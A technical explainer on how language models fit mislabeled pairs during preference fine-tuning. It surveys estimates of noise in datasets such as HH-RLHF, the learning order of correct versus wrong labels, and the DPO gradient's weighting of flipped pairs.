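# Memorization of mislabeled examples during language model preference fine-tuning

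## Preference pairs, wrong labels and what it means to memorize one

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller dataset, so that it answers questions and follows instructions the way people want. In preference fine-tuning, that dataset consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better response in each pair, and training shifts the model toward responses like the marked ones.

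Some preference labels favor the worse response. A large network can fit these wrong labels too, given enough passes over the data, and what it learns from them works against the purpose of the training. In image classification, networks often fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. If preference training works the same way, stopping early would leave many mistakes unlearned, and the labels a model fits last would be worth checking. Testing this requires defining what a wrong label is and what it means to memorize one.

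### How a pair comes about

One widely used public dataset is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, with no ties. They vetted workers mainly on writing quality rather than label accuracy, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

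Such a process produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ labeled chosen and a response $y_l$ labeled rejected (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing").

### From pairs to a loss

To learn from pairs, a training method needs a rule that links the quality of two responses to the choice between them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

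$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

A reward model is a network that produces these scores. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. In classic RLHF, a second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

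Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The second stage of RLHF has an exact mathematical solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the score through the model's own probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels in the subtraction. The difference in scores becomes the margin:

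$$m = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

and the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$.

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The first inner bracket measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training moves the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −38 and that of the rejected response from −45 to −53. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$ and the loss falls to 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the same model would have a margin of −1 and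 a loss of 1.31.

A positive margin therefore means that the model favors the response labeled as better. The formula does not account for which response is actually better, so on a mislabeled pair the loss can fall only if the model moves toward the worse response. The gradient of the loss determines how strongly the pair moves the model in that direction.

### Three things that go by the name of noise

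Researchers call preference data "noisy" for at least three different reasons, and the remedy for one is no remedy for the others.

In a flipped pair, the better response is labeled as rejected and the worse one as chosen. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs. The rejected response suggests a large dog bed and some toys. Swapping the labels would fix this pair.

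An ambiguous pair has no clearly right label. In an example from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Swapping this label would change very little, because a model could learn hardly anything from it.

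People also differ in what they prefer. Yeh and colleagues describe a user who wants more ideas for a visit to San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests a shopping district and craft beer. Either label is correct for somebody, so "correcting" it would replace one person's taste with another's.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, formally define the first two. In their mislabeled dataset, each label flips with the same probability ε, however obvious the right answer is. In their uncertain dataset, the labeler prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality and a larger $\omega$ makes the choice more random. With $\omega = 1$, a difference of 2 produces a wrong label 12% of the time and a difference of 0.2 produces one 45% of the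 time, so errors are concentrated in close pairs. This case is the Bradley-Terry model again, which means the standard training loss already accounts for some "wrong" choices on close pairs, but not for a confident mistake about a dog's Christmas present. Neither definition covers the San Diego pair, since both assume a single true score for every response.

A dataset with one label per pair loses these distinctions. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote among five people exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69.00% and 66.53% of pairs, but when they gave one overall verdict, they agreed on 61.65%. Some of the apparent carelessness in overall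 labels is probably people weighing the two criteria differently.

### How many labels are wrong

Papers on this subject commonly open by saying that more than 25% of HH-RLHF is noise, or that 20–40% of preference labels in general are. Both figures are based on real measurements, but neither came from checking a whole dataset's labels against a known truth.

Two studies support the 25% figure. Yeh and colleagues took eight high-ranking reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark for such models, and counted how many agreed with each human label. None agreed for 7.11% of the pairs, and only one to three agreed for another 18.66%, for a total of 25.77%. The share was 39% in the harmlessness part of the data and 21% in the helpfulness part.

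To find the causes of the disagreement, three annotators relabeled 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". Yeh and colleagues judged that 64% of the pairs that no reward model had supported and whose label the annotators also opposed were clear human mistakes. Among pairs on which the annotators disagreed with each other, only 2% were clear mistakes, and most of the rest reflected differences in taste, in criteria, or in ideas of how good a response has to be. If these figures hold, clear mistakes in the no-support group make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset (64% of 7.11%). The sample is tiny, and the low-support group surely adds more, but the share of provably flipped pairs could still be well below a quarter.

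Wang and colleagues reached their 25% differently. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF itself, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the difference between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, even though all ten models had trained on these labels. To check the method, the team had GPT-4 label a held-out set. It matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive differences, on 54.4% of those near zero, and on 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative ones. The most negative differences therefore do seem to identify flipped pairs, as far as GPT-4 is a fair judge. Near zero, agreement was close to chance, so a pair slightly below zero may be ambiguous rather than flipped.

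This estimate also depends on how long the ten models trained, and it would probably shrink with more training, because a model that had memorized every label would show a positive difference on every pair. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, rightly describe a negative difference as a sign of a possible mislabel. Im and Li cite both studies for a noise level above 25%. The two totals match, but that isn't evidence that the two methods flag the same pairs.

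The 20–40% figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiles noise rates from earlier work. It calls a preference noisy when it disagrees with a ground truth, such as the judgment of domain experts. Only one entry covers human labelers, the crowdworkers on MT-Bench (a set of test questions for chat models), at 19–37%. The other entries cover AI labelers (15% to about 41%) and reward models (21% to 37%). Those rates matter to anyone who uses machine-made labels, but they don't estimate the mistakes in human data. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later gave the 20–40% range as the noise level across various scenarios, whether the labelers are people or language models, and it includes Gao and colleagues among its references.

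Agreement rates are the other common source of such numbers. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 examples, which they suspected were an unrepresentative sample. Different error rates can produce the same agreement rate, so this figure doesn't imply that 37% of the labels are wrong. If two people each err on 25% of pairs, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of cases. Agreement would also be 63% if one of them never erred and the other erred on 37%, or if neither ever erred and 74% of the pairs were pure coin tosses.

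Agreement was higher in some other projects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists 77% between labelers and researchers on summaries, and 72.6% among labelers on instruction-following, after a screening that favored people who agreed with the researchers. In a test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was individual error that voting cancels out. If all of it had been independent across labelers, three votes should have raised agreement to about 81%. On some pairs, then, labelers must tend to differ from researchers in the same direction.

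### What it means to memorize a pair

Suppose a model now agrees with a flipped label. It may have memorized that pair, or it may have learned something general from other pairs that happens to favor the wrong response. The way to separate the two is to ask what the model would have done without the pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, do this with a measure called counterfactual memorization:

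$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,p \mid \text{pair not in training data}\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. For a reward model this is the Bradley-Terry probability, and for DPO the natural counterpart is $\sigma(m)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many training runs on different random samples of the data. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 such samples, with each pair present in 20 and absent from five. They included or left out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn the user's taste from one pair and apply it to a held-out one.

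The numbers below are invented, but they show how the measure behaves.

| Pair | Average $p$, pair in training | Average $p$, pair left out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, early in training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The same pair, late in training | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Correct and easy | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous, late in training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flipped, in line with a common labeling habit | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

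Models that never saw the flipped pair give its wrong label a probability of 0.30, so they mostly get the answer right. Training on the pair barely changes this early on, but late in training it makes the models favor the wrong label. The score of 0.55 measures how much of their agreement with that label comes from this one example. The pair in the last row is also mislabeled, but the models haven't memorized it. They would agree with its wrong label even without training on it, because many other pairs contain the same kind of mistake.

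A high score does not prove that a label is wrong, as the ambiguous pair shows, and an unusual pair with a correct label can score high too. A low score is equally hard to interpret alone, because both averages could be high or both could be low, so Verhoeven and colleagues also report the two averages separately. Measuring them takes a lot of compute, and each training run contributes to only one of them. If the loss on a known flipped pair falls during one run, memorization is a likely explanation, but confirming it requires runs without the pair.

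Memorizing a preference pair differs from the memorization at issue in copyright and privacy disputes, where a language model reproduces passages of its training text. A reward model outputs a number rather than text, so all it can memorize about a pair is which response was labeled "chosen". A DPO model can also memorize the label without being able to reproduce either response, because it can reach a large positive margin just by making the rejected response less likely.

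## Why neural networks usually learn correct labels first

The invented scores for a flipped pair were based on the assumption that a model's predictions contradict a wrong label early in training and match it later. Researchers have observed this order many times in image classification and can prove it for simple classifiers. There are exceptions, which help show what the order depends on.

### Random labels and real patterns

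In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how much a network can memorize. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on it without changing the training settings. The networks fitted over 99% of the random labels, but their accuracy on new images was about 10%, which is chance. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones.

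Limited capacity therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning wrong labels, but the order in which training fits the examples can help. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. (By "memorization" they mean whatever networks do when trained on noise, a looser definition than the counterfactual one.) They trained a small network for one epoch from 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while with random data its accuracy varied much less from image to image. Real images seem to contain patterns that a network reliably finds within one epoch, and some images seem to fit those patterns better than others.

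In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the rest. This pattern is the basis for using early stopping to counter label noise.

Neither team rigorously explained why networks learn correct labels first. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that theory had made more progress on deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late.

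### How the gradient changes during training

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two phases occur in an ordinary linear classifier. Their data form two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, one centered at $v$ and the other at $-v$. Each point $x_i$ is its cloud's center plus a random part of its own. The classifier computes a score $\theta \cdot x_i$ and predicts the first cloud if the score is positive. Let $s_i$ be the recorded label, +1 or −1, and let a share ε of these labels be wrong. Each step of gradient descent on the usual loss then moves $\theta$ in the direction

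$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i x_i \,\sigma(-s_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)$$

The last factor is the example's weight, which equals the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. The weight is 0.5 when the model assigns both labels the same probability, close to 0 when it strongly favors the given label, and close to 1 when it strongly favors the opposite one.

The rest of the term, $s_i x_i$, equals $v$ plus the example's own part if the label is correct, and $-v$ plus its own part if the label is wrong. The own parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel in the sum. Because most labels are correct, the $v$ terms outnumber the $-v$ terms, and the total points toward $v$. Moving toward $v$ makes the classifier better at predicting the true label of every example, including the mislabeled ones.

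The weights then shift. In a simplified case, 20 of 100 examples have wrong labels, and the model is equally confident about the true class of all 100.

| Score for the true class | Weight of each correct label | Weight of each wrong label | 80 correct labels together | 20 wrong labels together | Net movement along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 21.5 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
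| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Movement along $v$ stops when the model gives the true class a probability of 80%, the share of correct labels. The remaining gradient comes from the examples' own parts, where each wrong label counts four times as much as each correct one. In a space with enough dimensions, moving $\theta$ along one example's own part changes that example's score and hardly affects the others. The classifier can therefore memorize each wrong label by reversing its answer on that example alone.

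The theorem covers any noise rate below one half, but it requires tight clouds and nearly as many dimensions as examples (more than $1-\varepsilon$ dimensions per example). Under these conditions, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabeled points, measured against their true labels, rises from about 50% to above 99.99% in the early phase. This phase lasts for a number of steps at least proportional to one over the learning rate. With unlimited training, the classifier eventually fits every wrong label.

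Random label errors do less harm when there are more classes, because they are spread over more wrong answers. If 40% of the cat pictures in a ten-class dataset have a random wrong label, "cat" still has 60% of the labels and each other class has only about 4.4%. With two classes, all the wrong labels fall on the single alternative, so the same noise rate leaves a majority of 60 to 40. Preference data are the harder case because a preference pair has only two possible labels.

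Liu and colleagues did not extend the proof to deep networks, but the gradient of a deep network contains the same factor, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. They trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels. They also tracked the size of that factor during training and found that the correct labels dominated at first and the wrong ones afterward, as in the linear model.

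### Holding a model to its early predictions

If a model's early predictions are mostly right, training can use them to counteract wrong labels. Early-learning regularization, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps a running average $t_i$ of the model's past predictions for each example and adds a term that rewards agreement with it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log p_i(y_i) + \lambda \log\big(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\big)\Big], \qquad t_i \leftarrow \mu\, t_i + (1-\mu)\,p_i$$

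Here $p_i$ contains the model's current probabilities for all classes, and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability of the recorded label. The product $\langle p_i, t_i\rangle$ is large when the current prediction and the running average $t_i$ favor the same class. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term, and $\mu$ sets how slowly the average changes.

As a two-class example of this effect, suppose early learning has brought both the prediction and the running average to 0.9 for the true class, and $\lambda = 2$. A positive gradient lowers the model's score for the true class, and a negative one raises it.

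| Recorded label | Gradient from the ordinary loss | Gradient from the added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Correct | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Under the ordinary loss, the wrong label has nine times the influence of the correct one. The added term reverses that ratio without using any information about which label is wrong.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 81.9% and early-learning regularization reached 89.2%. With 80% random errors, they reached 53.8% and 73.9%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset contains a million shopping photos labeled from the surrounding text, so its errors occur naturally.

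The form of the added term matters. Liu and colleagues also tried a more obvious choice, penalizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the prediction and the running average. With a weak penalty, the network memorized the wrong labels much as it did in ordinary training. A stronger penalty only delayed the memorization. The network first overfitted its own early guesses, right or wrong, and then memorized the wrong labels. Early-learning regularization worked better in their tests, but it also relies on the early guesses. If a model starts out wrong about an example, the running average records the mistake and the added term reinforces it.

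### A long plateau in pretrained language models

Preference fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot about language. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied label noise in such a model on a simpler task. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. Before fine-tuning, they randomly shuffled some of the labels, at noise levels of up to 50%.

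BERT's training went through three phases, called fitting, settling and memorization. During fitting, performance rose quickly on both training and validation data. During settling, both stayed flat. In the third and fourth epochs, BERT learned almost no new examples, and it gave mislabeled examples their wrong labels less often than random guessing would have, because it was predicting the correct ones. During memorization, it fitted the wrong labels and its validation performance fell. Training performance rose in steps during this phase, which suggests that BERT found no pattern in the noise and fitted these examples only by seeing them repeatedly.

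The settling phase makes it easier to choose when to stop training. A pretrained image network that Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 began to memorize as soon as it had learned the pattern, so its performance peaked only briefly. BERT's validation performance stayed near its best during the settling phase, and with 30% noise it was only 0.9% below the result with clean labels. They conclude that training for a fixed number of epochs can be enough.

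That advice is harder to follow on noisier datasets, because the plateau got shorter as the noise increased. All the BERT runs also used the same learning rate, so the epoch numbers may not apply to other settings. The plateau seems to come from pretraining, since two related pretrained models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, also showed it, while a BERT with random starting weights did not.

BERT's resistance to noise also had a drawback, because BERT treated correct labels much like noise when it had too few examples of them. When the team removed most of the sentences containing a certain type of name, BERT needed at least 25 examples of that type to predict it at all, and about 100 before its performance leveled off.

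### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Validation accuracy shows when a model starts to memorize, but it shows little about what the model does with the mislabeled examples before then. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tracked those examples directly in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer. Every digit of each wrong answer differed from the correct one, so a model could not produce it by getting only some of the digits wrong. For example, the data might give 7143 for 3012 + 2473 instead of 5485.

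The team measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit on nearly 100% of the mislabeled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, this accuracy began to drop as the model gave the wrong answers it was trained on. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of those wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. The model learned in a similar order on a second task, which required combining two facts about invented people.

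Before the turning point, the model was about as accurate on the mislabeled sums as on sums outside the training set. Training on a sum with a wrong label had made almost no difference yet to how the model answered it.

The model still calculated the correct result after memorizing the wrong labels. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity in each layer into a prediction. On the mislabeled sums, the third of the four layers predicted the correct digit about 50% of the time and the wrong digit given in the label about 10% of the time. In the last layer, these figures were close to 0% and 100%. The model had therefore kept much of what it had learned about addition, and the last layer replaced the result for particular sums.

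These models were tiny, had no pretraining and were trained on few errors. The paper says that performance on new sums would eventually collapse at higher noise rates. It also doesn't claim that networks always learn the correct answer first, and it cites grokking as a counterexample, where a network memorizes its whole training set and learns the general rule only much later.

### A case where wrong labels came first

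Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order in a task known for grokking. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which results start again from 0 after 112, and gave some of the training sums random wrong answers. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat faster than the correct ones. This happened with several optimizers, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

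The networks trained on the full batch, which means that every update used the whole training set. To explain the result, Liu and Lu split the gradient of the loss into the sum over the correct labels, $G_c$, and the sum over the wrong ones, $G_n$. For a small step, the average improvement per example in each group is proportional to

$$s_c = \frac{\langle G_c,\, G_c + G_n\rangle}{n_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{\langle G_n,\, G_c + G_n\rangle}{n_n}$$

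where $n_c$ and $n_n$ are the numbers of correct and wrong labels. At the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but each update still improved both groups. Liu and Lu argue that the wrong labels gained more per example because their group is so small.

Group size can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller group also has a smaller total gradient. The two clouds of points make this clear. Suppose that each example's gradient has a shared part with squared length $a$, which points the opposite way for wrong labels, and an own part with squared length $b$. The formulas then become

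$$s_c = b + (n_c - n_n)\,a, \qquad s_n = b - (n_c - n_n)\,a$$

With 95 correct and 5 wrong labels, $b = 1$ and $a = 0.01$, the correct labels improve at a rate of 1.9 and the wrong ones at 0.1. If $a$ is 0, both rates are 1. In this simplified case, even a weak shared pattern makes the model learn the correct labels faster, and the gap is larger when fewer labels are wrong. The model can learn the wrong labels first only if the correct ones share almost no pattern at the start and some other factor favors the wrong ones.

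Modular addition fits that description. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information that 5 comes after 4. Two sums that share one number never have the same answer, so learning one helps little with the other. The network learns the general rule only long after it has fitted the training set. In four-digit addition, by contrast, the first digits of the two numbers almost determine the first digit of the answer. The data of Du and colleagues had only 16 combinations of first digits, and each occurred in about 2,500 training sums, nearly all with correct answers.

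Liu and Lu also report the effect on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, but this evidence is much weaker. With 5% wrong labels, the network's predictions after one epoch matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. Coincidence alone would produce this result. A network that names the right digit on 2.86% of the images names a wrong one on the other 97.14%, and a random wrong label matches that wrong digit one time in nine, or on 10.8% of the images. With 20% wrong labels, the same calculation gives 10.8%, and the measured figure was 10.75%. In the second epoch, the predictions matched more than 46% of the correct labels and about 6% of the wrong ones. The network started out worse than chance at recognizing digits, but these figures don't suggest that it had fitted any wrong labels. The modular addition result does not have this problem, because coincidence could account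 for less than 1% of matches there.

### What the order depends on

Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. In full-batch training, every update includes the same wrong labels and pushes the model toward them again. With small batches, the wrong labels change from one update to the next, and a step that helps fit one generally doesn't help fit another. This is plausible, but full-batch training alone does not reverse the order. The theorem about the two clouds also assumes updates on the full dataset, and in that setting the model learns the correct labels first.

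The more important condition is that many correct labels share a pattern the model can learn early. Pretraining probably helps, since a model that already represents the relevant features has less to learn. The missing plateau in the untrained BERT also suggests that pretraining helps. A preference dataset in which the better response is usually the more accurate or more polite one should meet this condition more easily than modular addition does.

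Networks learn correct labels first only if the wrong labels don't share a pattern. In all the experiments that showed this order, the researchers chose the errors at random. If labelers often make the same mistake, such as preferring the longer response regardless of its content, the gradients from those mistakes also add up, and a model can learn the mistake as early as it learns anything else.

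How abruptly a network shifts from general learning to memorization depends on its architecture and optimizer. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared the internal representations of image networks at different points in training, on data with and without wrong labels. The shift was more abrupt in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, and with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Language models are transformers, but developers usually train them with variants of Adam, so it is unclear from these results how abrupt the shift should be in preference training.

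Even when all these conditions hold, a model learns correct labels earlier only as a group, and it can learn individual ones late. The shared pattern does little to help a model learn a correct label on an unusual example, so the model has to fit that label through the example's own features, as it would a wrong label. For example, the rare types of names that BERT failed to learn had correct labels. A label that a model fits late may therefore be wrong, or its example may have too few others like it.

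## What a wrong pair does to the DPO update

Preference fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and most of its labels are usually correct, so it should meet the main conditions for learning the correct labels first. Whether DPO learns them first depends on the gradient of its loss, which determines how strongly each pair changes the model and how that strength shifts as the model's preferences come to match some labels and contradict others.

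### How hard one pair pulls

The loss for a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the two terms with $\pi_\theta$ change during training. By the chain rule, a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\Big]$$

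The bracket is the direction that widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's weight. As in the linear classifier, $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are:

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
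| −1 | 0.27 | 0.073 |
| 0 (start) | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

A pair has little effect on the DPO update when the model already agrees with its label, and a large effect when the model disagrees. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, considered this weighting important and found that the language model could degenerate without it. If the labels are correct, the weighting concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But the formula does not distinguish the model's mistakes from the labeler's, and Liang and colleagues point out the risk that a flipped pair gets more weight the more clearly the model favors the better response.

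The weight can't exceed $\beta$, however, and every pair starts at $\beta/2$ because every margin starts at 0. A flipped pair's weight can therefore at most double, while a correct pair's weight can fall nearly to 0. Flipped pairs come to dominate the gradient mainly because the weights of correct pairs shrink.

Reward-model training has the same weight without the factor $\beta$, with the difference between the two scores in place of $m$.

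### The point where wrong labels balance correct ones

The balance between correct and wrong labels in the linear classifier has a direct counterpart in DPO. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are flipped. Suppose also that one shared direction in the model's parameters, such as a general preference for accurate answers, raises the margin of every correct pair to $m$ and lowers the margin of every flipped pair to $-m$. The two groups pull equally hard along this direction when

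$$0.8\,\sigma(-m) = 0.2\,\sigma(m)$$

Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$, this happens when $e^m = 4$, or $m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, the same value as for the classifier. The table shows how the loss changes along the way.

| $m$ | Loss of a correct pair | Loss of a flipped pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.513 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.500 |
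| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.527 |

Up to the balance point, the average loss falls even though the loss on every flipped pair rises. At the balance point, each flipped pair contributes four times as much to the gradient as each correct one, so the two groups' contributions cancel, at 160 each (in units of $\beta$). Moving further along the shared direction would raise the average loss. From then on, the loss can fall only if the model memorizes labels, fitting them through features peculiar to single pairs, such as a name or an odd phrase that occurs in one response and nowhere else.

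At $\beta = 0.1$, lifting a flipped pair's margin from −1.39 to 0 requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of about a million ($4^{10}$). Changing one token's probability can do this, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word pieces that the model predicts one at a time. For example, lowering the probability of a single distinctive token in the rejected response from 0.1 to one in ten million would be enough.

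Memorizing flipped pairs also weakens their pull against the shared direction. If training raises the margins of half of them from −1.39 to +1.39, each of those pairs' weights drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The flipped pairs' total pull falls from 160 to 100, while the correct pairs' pull stays at 160, so the model starts moving toward the better responses again. In this idealized case, memorizing wrong labels doesn't undo what the model learned from the correct ones, much as in the addition models of Du and colleagues.

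Real training departs from the example in several ways:

- Pairs don't all respond equally to the shared direction. The margin of an obvious pair may pass 2 while that of an ambiguous pair stays near 0.
- The two stages overlap. Each pair's gradient includes its peculiar features from the first step, so some memorization happens well before the balance point.
- Features that seem peculiar to one pair may occur in other prompts too, in which case memorizing a wrong label does affect the model elsewhere.
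- The flips are random, while real labeling mistakes can follow a pattern.
- A short run with a low learning rate may end long before the margins reach 1.39. The correct pairs then outweigh the flipped ones along the shared direction throughout training.

### What random flips do to the best margin

The balance point is one case of a more general rule. Suppose many people label the same two responses, A and B, and a share $q$ of them record A as the chosen one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, write the expected gradient under noise as a mixture of the gradients for the two possible labels. For DPO, the labels for A pull with $q\,\sigma(-m)$ and the labels for B pull back with $(1-q)\,\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favor of A. The difference simplifies to

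$$q\,\sigma(-m) - (1-q)\,\sigma(m) = q - \sigma(m)$$

which is the share of labels for A minus the probability that the model gives to A. It is zero at

$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the same optimum in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a corresponding rule for single steps, which raise a response's probability if that response truly wins more often than the model implies.

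If a share $p$ of people prefer A and each label flips at random with probability ε, the recorded share is $q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$. The table shows the effect at a noise rate of 20%.

| People who prefer A | Labels for A after flips | Best margin without flips | Best margin with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 1.39 |

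The last row is the balance point from the 1,000 pairs. If ε is below one half, random flips shrink the best margin but never reverse its sign. A model at this optimum would be less confident than it should be but would still favor the right response.

### Why a single label has no best margin

A typical preference dataset contains each pair once, with one label. The observed share for that label is 100%, so $\log(q/(1-q))$ is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that if no response occurs in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as every margin goes to infinity. This holds for any value of $\beta$, although a different $\beta$ can slow the approach. Real models don't have a separate parameter for each response, but Fisch and colleagues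 argue that the assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters.

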